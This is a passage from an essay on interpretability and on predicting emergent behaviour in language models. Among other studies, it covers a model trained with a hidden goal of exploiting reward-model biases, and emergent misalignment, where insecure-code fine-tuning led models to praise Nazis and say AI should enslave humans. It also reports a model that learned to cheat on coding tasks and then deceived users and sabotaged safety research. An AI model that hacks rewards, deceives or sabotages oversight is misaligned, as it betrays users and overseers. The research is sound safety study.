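Matolcsi also points out that the explanation has to develop alongside the network from the start of training, which is difficult in practice because companies often build new models by continuing to train old ones. If ARC arrived after the first stage, it might have to ask the company to start training again from scratch.

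Even if all this worked, people would get answers to their questions without learning how the model works. In Christiano's example, the estimator should be able to predict how often one chess program will beat another, using less computation than playing the games would take. If the first program stopped trying to win in certain positions, its estimated chance of winning from them would fall, but the output wouldn't mention "trying". Nor would the estimator report that a model was attempting to take over. Someone would have to ask how likely it was that an investigation of the model's actions would find something horribly wrong, and notice that the probability had gone up.

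## How far the mechanisms of language models can be described

Reverse engineers, unlike ARC, need explanations that people can read. Their programme therefore depends on whether a large model learns something compact or a long list of special cases. Arithmetic is a good test case because people know a short procedure for adding whole numbers, so a compact solution exists. Researchers can also test a description on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

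### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To locate the parts involved, they ran a model on one problem, replaced the activity of a single part with its activity from another problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. They found that a few attention components copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. The MLP layers, which process each token separately, then produce the answer.

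In Llama3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, about 200 units in each of 16 layers are enough to produce the answer to an arithmetic problem. Most respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of the answers in that range. Others respond to properties of a single number, such as whether it is even. Their small effects add up to an answer that no unit works out by itself. For example, if some units favour answers from 150 to 180 and others favour answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are favoured by both. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

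The parts they located recover 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer. This shows that they found the right parts, but not that they described them correctly, because the test kept the model's own activity in those parts and replaced everything else with averages. The main evidence for the description is that 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation fit at least one type of heuristic. That standard was fairly loose, because a unit matched if the prompts that activated it overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic covers.

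Switching units off was a better test. Switching off the units for one heuristic lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. The heuristics also helped explain the model's mistakes. When the model got a problem wrong, it still had plenty of relevant heuristics, but they pushed less strongly towards the right answer.

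### Numbers on circles

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined three models, including two from the earlier study, and found a more orderly structure. The models represent each number by its position on several circles, as small networks do for modular addition, and also along a line. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 share a position, so this circle records the last digit. The circle with period 100 and the line record roughly how large the number is. When the researchers replaced one model's representation of a number with a nine-term formula, the formula restored the right answer about 86% as strongly as the original representation did.

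Kantamneni and Tegmark then kept 1% of this model's units and replaced the rest with averages, and the model still completed 80% of the prompts. When they calculated the inputs to these units from the circles and the line, instead of taking them from the model, it kept about three quarters of that performance. This figure is lower than 96% but more informative, because the experiment tests the description as well as the location. The gap in the account is the step that turns the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum, which they couldn't isolate. Researchers had disagreed about the same step in modular addition.

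The best evidence for compactness comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February, even though the model represents the months on a circle of 12. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14. The model handles weekdays and hours the same way. For some questions about months that the model got wrong, the correct sum was still present inside it, so the mistake came from the conversion.

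In the layer where the addition happens, Feucht and colleagues found 28 important units, about 0.2% of the layer. They fall into groups that work on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other units in that layer left it at 86%. Every other layer kept working normally, so these results don't show that the 28 units can add on their own. The study also doesn't establish how the model turns 14 into February.

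Even so, one mechanism that serves four tasks is much more compact than four separate lists. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a circuit this general gives people a reason to trust the model on sums they haven't tested, as long as the circuit still controls the answer.

### Two routes to 95

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the sum at roughly 92. Another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

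The second pathway relies on features that act like entries in an addition table, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9". The model needs these intermediate features because a single step can't detect "the sum is 5" in general. Suppose a feature becomes active when A(x) + B(y) is above zero, where A(x) is the contribution of the first number and B(y) that of the second. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then A(1) + B(4) and A(2) + B(3) are both positive, and so is their total. The same four terms make up A(1) + B(3) and A(2) + B(4), so at least one of these must be positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

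When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. When they suppressed the features for 9, it answered 91, although 6 and 6 would give a last digit of 2. The pathways are clearly involved, but the account doesn't predict the result of every intervention. There is also no figure to compare with the 96%, because Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these pathways reproduce. Their diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise the text as arithmetic.

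The pathways also differ from the model's own account of what it did. When asked how it got 95, Claude described the standard method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and separately learned to add.

### Rules of thumb or one method?

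These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A unit that favours answers ending in 5 is a rule of thumb on its own, but it is also part of a wave that repeats every ten numbers. Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, although they prefer "graph of heuristics" because the simple rules feed into more precise ones. They also regard their features as high- and low-precision versions of the method with circles. A long list of heuristics can therefore have a short description, as Rule 90's tangled pattern does.

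But the short description covers only the core of addition, which also seems to involve many special cases. Some of Claude's important features respond to numbers with particular leading digits, such as those starting with 95, and these features can't be described with waves. The bag of heuristics also differs between operations, and roughly 45% of the units that are important for each operation aren't important for any of the others.

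It is also unclear how far the core extends. All these studies used numbers that the model reads as single tokens. For two-digit numbers, the rough size and last digit of the answer nearly determine it, but for ten-digit numbers they would leave most of the middle digits open. Carrying would then matter much more, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that the known circuits hardly explain it. Researchers can read information about carries from a model's activations, but they haven't shown that the model uses it. The paper therefore questions whether the model relies on the circuits found so far or whether they are only an incidental part of the computation.

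### Attribution graphs

The Anthropic researchers found the pathways for 36 + 59 with an attribution graph, a map of the features behind one output. Making one takes several steps.

1. Train a stand-in for the model's MLP layers. It has millions of features, but a penalty in training keeps all but a few of them inactive at any time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest stand-in had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.
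2. Choose a prompt and run the original model on it. Fix the attention as it was in that run, and add an error term wherever the stand-in's activity differs from the model's. The stand-in now gives exactly the same output.
3. Draw an arrow from each active feature to the later ones it affects. The strength of the arrow is the feature's activity multiplied by a weight, so a feature with activity 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5.
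4. Remove the features and arrows that contribute least, then group similar features by hand and label them.
5. Suppress or add features in the original model to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

One of the clearest results came from the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore doing more than repeating a memorised sentence, although the graph also shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

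The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is their own judgement, not a score on a fixed test, and they add that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Without the error terms, the stand-in is also only a rough copy of the original model. For a smaller 18-layer model, the stand-in's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts.

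Some of the failures clearly come from the method. Because the graphs take attention as given, they can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. When "Aunt" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how the model found it, which older methods can explain. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model chooses "B" because B is marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, the graph had almost nothing but error terms for the scrambled words, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

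The method can also make a model look more complicated than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the stand-in had divided the concept into many narrower features. Larger stand-ins divided concepts even more finely.

Still, the complexity isn't all an artefact. The graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows, and removing most of them has a cost. These figures are for one prompt that asked for an acronym:

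| Nodes kept in the graph | Share of important inputs explained |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

A graph that fits on a page therefore leaves out a good deal. Lindsey and colleagues call massive complexity their most consistent finding, and they saw several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt. This parallel structure is the strongest evidence here against a compact description, and experiments that suppress one pathway while leaving another mostly intact suggest that the structure really is in the model.

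Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024. Far more capable models have since replaced it, and the success rate of a quarter may not hold for them. The 2026 work on months and weekdays used an even smaller model, so the most detailed descriptions are of models much less capable than the strongest ones.

### Sparse autoencoders

The stand-in behind an attribution graph is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which for several years was the leading tool for finding features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ and a strength aᵢ, which can't be negative. The autoencoder approximates an activation x by x̂ = Σ aᵢdᵢ, and a common form of training minimises

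‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in the copy, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the activation is (1.2, 1.6) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions can reproduce it with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, for a total of 2.8. The third can reproduce it alone with a strength of 2, so training favours that one. Researchers hope that the directions chosen this way match the concepts the model uses.

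In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help with a practical task: detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to train the detector. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, which uses labelled examples to find one direction in the model's activity that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and does not explain the rest of that activity. The probe worked very well and needed little computation, and the sparse autoencoders did worse. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

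This doesn't show that the model lacks simple features, and the probe's success suggests it has at least one, since a single direction was enough to detect harmful intent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests the tool more directly, using artificial data built from known features. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, yet accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well and miss nearly all the features that produced them. Its failure on a language model is thus weak evidence about whether the model is compact.

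### Training networks to have simple circuits

Researchers can train models that are easier to understand instead of looking for better tools. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance at a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

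The circuit for matching quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value if the mark is double and a negative one if it is single. Later, an attention component finds the detected mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model produces the matching mark. When the researchers removed only these parts, the network did badly at the task.

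Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and if the average is high, the model closes the list as if it were inside another. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long lists, and it did, even with none of its parts removed. Long lists also made ordinary models of similar ability fail. This is unusually good evidence that the researchers understood the circuit, because their explanation led them to failures outside the cases they had used to find it.

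Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. When the researchers kept the total number of weights fixed and set more of them to zero, the circuits became simpler but the model got worse at predicting code. Making the whole network larger improved the balance between simplicity and ability, but they couldn't yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the strongest ordinary ones.

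These results support a milder version of Wolfram's trade-off between power and understandability. At this scale, a readable network can do what a tangled one does, but it has to be much larger, like his hand-built array for Rule 30, and it needs more compute. The results also suggest that the tasks don't require some of the complexity in ordinary models, which comes from packing many functions into few units. This is encouraging for building more readable models, but it doesn't make existing ones easier to describe.

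*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. People would still have to work out how the explained weights act together. Gao and colleagues have also begun to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with translators between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark, though a second example worked less well.

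### The field's record

Hendrycks and Hiscott think results like these don't justify the effort. In AI Frontiers, they review more than a decade of interpretability research and describe its returns as "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of a network's layers to random values. A unit in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months studying a group of components in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found that its explanation of them held less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the field should receive fewer resources and that safety plans should assume it will fail.

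Their list fairly records tools that disappointed, but it is weaker evidence about the models. If a saliency map hardly depends on a network's weights, it can't show whether those weights contain anything compact. The article also appeared in May 2025, before the work on sparse networks and the 28 addition units. The bracket circuit is a good counterexample to their argument that short explanations lose edge cases, since it helped researchers find one. But it comes from a small model doing a simple task, so it doesn't resolve their doubts about scale.

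For larger models, the best reply may be an experiment on a model trained to have a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for poems followed by a second rhyme about writing the poem. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for these biases were active in every chat with a user, even when the subject had nothing to do with them. Suppressing the features cut the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The method revealed something about the model's behaviour that its answers alone would not have shown. But the researchers already knew about the goal, and they warn that their method would probably miss important problems in other models.

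### Complete or useful understanding

This mixed record has divided interpretability researchers. Some still want to understand a whole network. Gao and colleagues suggest building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, hoping that the same kinds of circuit also appear in larger models. Others accept partial understanding if it is useful. They include Neel Nanda, who reverse-engineered modular addition and later took part in DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders.

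The pragmatic researchers want to measure progress on real tasks. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, it isn't clear that a method represents progress unless it measurably improves something useful. The post still leaves room for more ambitious versions of sparse autoencoders. Testing methods on real tasks helps protect researchers from explanations that only look convincing. For years, many judged autoencoders by how well they reproduced activations, but tests on the artificial data showed that this was a poor guide to whether the autoencoders had found the right features.

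But the standard favours problems that people can already recognise. To train a probe for harmful intent, someone has to supply examples of it, and nobody can label examples of a kind of deception they haven't thought of. The main attraction of a complete description is finding problems nobody has thought of, which Amodei hopes a scan could do. This kind of success is also the hardest to measure in advance.

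The ambitious researchers have not yet solved the problem of how long such a description would be. Gao and colleagues expect that, even if their method scales, the circuits for complex behaviour will be so large that people may need automated tools to understand them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". As a compromise, they suggest training a sparse model to match an ordinary one only in a narrow area, such as deception or refusing requests. This would take much less computation than explaining everything, but researchers would again have to decide beforehand what to look for.

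## Predicting emergent behaviour or explaining it afterwards

Someone who could predict how a model will misbehave would know what to look for inside it. Prediction is hardest for a model that doesn't exist yet, because it has no weights to study. Developers have to rely on smaller models, the early stages of training and general principles learned from other models. Training is a long process in which each step starts from the result of the last, so the no-shortcut argument may fit it better than a single forward pass. If the argument holds for training, developers can only find out what a training run will produce by carrying it out.

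### Abilities that appear in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) drew attention to tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Bedau uses the word differently, and Krakauer and colleagues consider this definition too loose. Their example is a three-digit addition test on which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%.

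People also misjudged why the smaller models failed. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. But PaLM, a later model with no major design change, beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

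In reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes the jumps to the way researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
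|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The model improves steadily from one row to the next, but the share of perfect answers jumps from 0.11 to 0.60. At p = 0.5, only one answer in 1,024 is perfect, so a 100-question test would probably record none and the ability would seem absent. Similarly, if errors in the three digits of a sum were independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would mean that the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right, a less abrupt rise.

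Schaeffer and colleagues used GPT-3's arithmetic to test whether sudden gains in ability depend on how answers are scored. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but used many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

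Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six tasks, small models' loss improved while their accuracy stayed near chance, but the researchers couldn't tell from this how large a model would have to be before its accuracy rose. A score that gives partial credit doesn't remove that problem, because someone who needs a correct sum gains little from one with a single wrong digit. One could use such a score to forecast p and then raise it to the tenth power, but small errors in the forecast would grow. If the forecast for p is 0.95, give or take 0.02, the forecast probability of a perfect answer ranges from 48% to 74%.

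Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes models that began to improve on two sets of exam questions only once their training loss fell below a certain level, even under the Brier score. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports sudden changes that occur together on several continuous measures. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) presents a retrieval task that a network can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, whatever the scoring method.

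In the retrieval task, understanding allows prediction, because anyone who knows how many layers each level of difficulty requires can tell before training which networks will fail. With the exam questions, developers had to observe one model to learn the level of loss at which the ability appears. They may then be able to predict when the next model will reach that level.

### What developers can forecast

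Developers can forecast the loss itself quite well. It falls along a smooth curve as models get larger and training uses more computation, so developers fit the curve to small models and extend it to larger ones. For instance, if loss is proportional to N^−0.1, where N is the number of parameters, every tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by about 0.79. According to *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), companies use such curves to plan training runs and to notice early when one is going wrong.

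Forecasting particular abilities is much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate. The loss curve can still be smooth because it is an average. If a hundred skills each appear suddenly but at different times, their total can still rise smoothly. Biderman and colleagues cite research that measured the loss separately for different kinds of text and found such sudden improvements hidden in the average.

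Prediction works better when models differ only in scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that the accuracy of such models on tasks often follows a simple power law in computation. But most developers train models further after they have learned to predict text, and models that used similar amounts of computation can then have very different abilities. The paper therefore estimates the best performance that a given amount of computation is likely to allow, instead of one model's score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) abandons fixed formulas, but still describes reliably forecasting performance on tasks as a challenge, even with carefully chosen scores.

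Biderman and colleagues report that a large model's early checkpoints (copies of its weights saved during training) predict what it will memorise better than fully trained smaller models do. Even so, without training a large model, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages it will memorise.

All these forecasts concern behaviour that someone already knows how to measure. They offer no help with behaviour that nobody has thought to test.

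### Training on insecure code

The best-studied surprise of this kind is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one bad thing makes it behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw.

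The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice to a user who was bored. Betley and colleagues asked eight open questions many times and had an unmodified GPT-4o score each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values. They discarded incoherent answers and counted the remaining answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

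Three comparisons narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved. Models trained on the same insecure code mostly did too when the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without showing the same broad malice, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that models generalise from the apparent intent behind the training examples rather than from their content.

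Emergent misalignment is real, but the headline rates need some care because they depend heavily on what researchers train on and what they ask. A referee for the journal Nature, in the published reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, pointed out that on questions chosen in advance, every model except GPT-4o had a rate of about 3% or less. A critical comment on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* adds that an openly available Qwen model had a rate of only 4–6%. But the paper itself also reports that three new datasets produced models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% before, and that the effect occurs even in a model with half a billion parameters.

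### Did anyone see it coming?

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. Owain Evans, who supervised the insecure-code research, describes what may be the same survey in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. His team described the experiment to people without revealing the outcome, and the people they asked didn't expect it. He calls the survey "little", so it can't show how common the failure was. He also knows of no theory that implied the result beforehand. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* says that, as far as the researchers know, nobody had predicted it.

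The Nature referees already knew the result, but they disagreed about how surprising it was. One called the spread from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising. Another thought that earlier findings readily explained it, and objected to the word "emergent". In 2024, researchers had found that a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The referee reasoned that training on a narrow set of bad examples could disable refusal, and that the damage would naturally extend to other subjects.

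This explanation fits the comparisons badly. If training on insecure code worked by disabling refusal, the resulting models should have complied with harmful requests, but they mostly didn't. Models that had learned to comply should also have become broadly malicious, but they didn't. An explanation that makes a result seem obvious afterwards can still lead to wrong predictions.

### A direction for bad character

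Later studies, described by Betley and colleagues, offer a better explanation by tracing the misbehaviour to a few features or directions. One study used sparse autoencoders and found that training on insecure code strengthens features for certain kinds of character, including a "toxic persona". These features then become active on prompts unrelated to code. Other researchers found directions that increase the misbehaviour when added to a model's activity and reduce it when subtracted. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad example converge on a shared direction.

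That doesn't explain why a model would learn to be bad in general when writing bad code was enough. Evans suggests that the model learns the more plausible character. The text that models learn from contains few characters who sabotage Python programs but are kind and honest about everything else, and many who are simply bad. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* supports this with measurements showing that models can learn the narrow behaviour, but that the general one is more stable and more efficient. Evans doesn't consider the explanation complete, because networks can also learn very specific habits.

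If this is roughly right, it is good news for people who hope for higher-level laws. A small number of variables seems to influence malicious advice, deception and praise for dictators, even though each could have had its own mechanism.

### Has the explanation predicted anything?

Researchers proposed these directions after seeing the misbehaviour, so it is a weak test that the directions account for it. Using the explanation to predict something unknown is a better test.

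The most direct attempt is *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The researchers looked for the relevant directions in a model before anyone had fine-tuned it to misbehave, and found a small group of directions, or subspace, that four unrelated subjects shared. If fine-tuning causes misbehaviour by using this existing subspace, blocking the subspace should prevent the misbehaviour. When the researchers removed the model's activity in the subspace throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. When they added this activity to the original model, up to 45.4% of answers became misaligned without any fine-tuning.

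These predictions about interventions succeeded, and the researchers compared the results with the effects of random directions. But removing the same directions from the changes that training makes to the weights left the rate unchanged at 26.6%. So the explanation identifies the directions that carry the misbehaviour, but doesn't yet account for how training leads the model to use them.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's internal activations on a test question before fine-tuning can be used to predict how well aligned its answer will be afterwards. Even a misaligned model answers some questions much worse than others, so these predictions could show developers where to test first. However, they still concern a known effect and a chosen set of questions.

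The record on new situations is mixed. After the insecure-code result, researchers got the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Evans also describes an experiment at Anthropic, using something close to the company's normal training, in which a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive users and sabotage safety research. These cases support the general idea, but people could have guessed that other bad examples might work like the first without knowing about directions.

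Another case fits the explanation less well. Companies keep some models that answer every request, however harmful, to measure what a model could do without safeguards. Evans says some of Anthropic's had malicious tendencies of their own, which the company hadn't intended or known about. He thinks learning to help with bad activities probably gives a model a somewhat bad disposition. Yet in the original experiment, models that had learned to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly malicious. The amount or kind of training may account for the difference. But if the explanation is compatible with both outcomes, it didn't clearly predict either.

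Nor does it predict how strong the effect will be. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both from families with more than 200 billion parameters, and suggests that smaller models may lack the capacity for it. That is hard to reconcile with the half-billion-parameter model, unless the dataset matters as much as the size. Evans gives a plausible reason why it might. To recognise insecure code as malicious, a model has to spot the flaw and realise that the user doesn't know about it, whereas even a weak model can tell that some medical advice is harmful.

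*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models and thirteen datasets using the same procedure and found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. A single misalignment score therefore leaves out differences that people would care about. This finding also makes it seem less likely that a single direction fully explains misalignment, even if it is good for detecting it.

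### Studying training over time

Biderman and colleagues think the trouble starts with studying only finished models. They think researchers usually ask why a model gave a particular answer, when the more scientific question is why it developed the behaviour at all. They compare this to film-makers ignoring problems during shooting and hoping to fix them in the edit. They want a theory of training that would let people predict a model's properties, then correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also notes that most interpretability research examines a single checkpoint.

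Some facts about a finished network make sense only if you know how it developed during training. For example, some units in image networks respond to just one kind of object. Later research found that these units, which had seemed important for recognising things, harm performance and are left over from an early stage of training. Watching training can also show which change comes first. Language models develop an internal representation of sentence structure quite suddenly, before they improve at grammar. By changing when this representation developed, researchers confirmed that it helped to cause the improvement.

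Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives a simple example of linking a mechanism to a behaviour this way. The word "lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Small language models begin to separate such meanings after about 1,000 training steps. At about the same time, some attention heads in the smallest model begin to focus on the informative word, such as "marinated". Switching off the relevant heads made models worse at separating the meanings, but had no such effect at checkpoints from before they had learned to do so. The effect was smaller in larger models because other heads had a similar function.

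This is better evidence than a match in one finished model, where two things may occur together by chance, but it is still an explanation of a run that has already happened. We can use it to predict other runs only if the same stages recur in them, and some do. Language models first learn how common each word is, then which pairs of words are common, then longer sequences. Trott reports that this order appears in models of many sizes trained on different texts.

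Havlík gives a reason to doubt that much else will recur. He thinks it is practically impossible to predict when a network will acquire an ability, and compares networks to chaotic systems such as the weather. He cites a finding that changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect the result as much as replacing every initial weight with a new random number. But a small change that alters all the weights need not alter what the model does. Trott found that larger models that start from different random weights end up making similar predictions, and converge sooner than small ones. This resembles the coarse-grained automata, whose details are much harder to predict than their large-scale pattern.

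The similarity is weakest near the point at which an ability appears, which is where people most need a forecast. Biderman and colleagues cite research showing that, near this point, models that differ only by chance fall into groups that generalise differently and use different internal mechanisms. A developer who has trained one such model could therefore be wrong about how the next one will behave.

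Emergent misalignment shows how much the details of training can matter. Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model every 10 steps while it learned to write insecure code. Its coding diverged first from that of a model trained on secure code, and its misbehaviour became distinguishable after about 40 steps. Both differences kept growing, and they concluded that stopping early would not be a simple cure. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that stopping early is a simple cure in most cases, because models master the task before they become misaligned. Stopping at the right point preserved over 90% of their performance on the task. The two studies used different models, and developers cannot tell in advance from either result which one their own model will resemble. They can find out by testing checkpoints, which takes little compute for fine-tuning.

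Biderman and colleagues are right that we can learn things from a model's training history that we can't learn from its final weights. They hope, more ambitiously, that a theory of training will predict abilities and dangerous behaviour as accurately as it predicts loss. This is mostly a programme for future research, and they present it that way. They also warn that prediction isn't enough, because someone could fit a curve to past runs and forecast the next one correctly without knowing why the curve has that shape.

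### When a late explanation saves work

Whether an explanation after the event counts as a shortcut depends on how often the event will recur. With Langton's ant, watching one run was enough to make later runs unnecessary. Emergent misalignment is similar, though far less exact. Discovering it required an experiment whose result surprised the people running it, but developers can now check a new dataset for signs of malicious intent, or monitor or block a known direction during fine-tuning.

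This is a shortcut for repairing a model, screening training data and watching for a known failure. The developer doesn't have to sample thousands of answers on every subject to learn that something has gone wrong. It may also help establish responsibility, since an account of how a failure arose can show whether the developer ignored a known risk.

Explaining a behaviour afterwards is much less useful for deciding whether a new kind of training is safe. The researchers who found the persona subspace could look for it in an untouched model, but they knew what to look for because others had already trained models that misbehaved. Researchers have no such examples for a failure that nobody has seen. Waiting for the first case does little harm if it is a small laboratory experiment, but if it is a widely used agent that causes serious harm, an explanation can only protect people from later cases.

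Researchers could measure how much the current explanation helps predict emergent behaviour by repeating the expert survey with datasets that nobody has tried. Half of the experts would receive the account of personas and shared directions, and all would record their predictions before fine-tuning began. If the informed half predicted no better, the explanation would still be useful for repairing models, but not for anticipating new behaviour.

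## Whether people can absorb what an AI system has learned

Experts given a good account of emergent misalignment would still have to absorb it before it could improve their forecasts. Sarkar (2022) notes in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that a reader can absorb only so much. Explanations therefore have to leave out more as models grow larger.

But how much people can absorb depends on what they already know. An expert can learn from a hint that would mean nothing to a beginner. The best test of how much experts can absorb used some of the world's strongest chess players.

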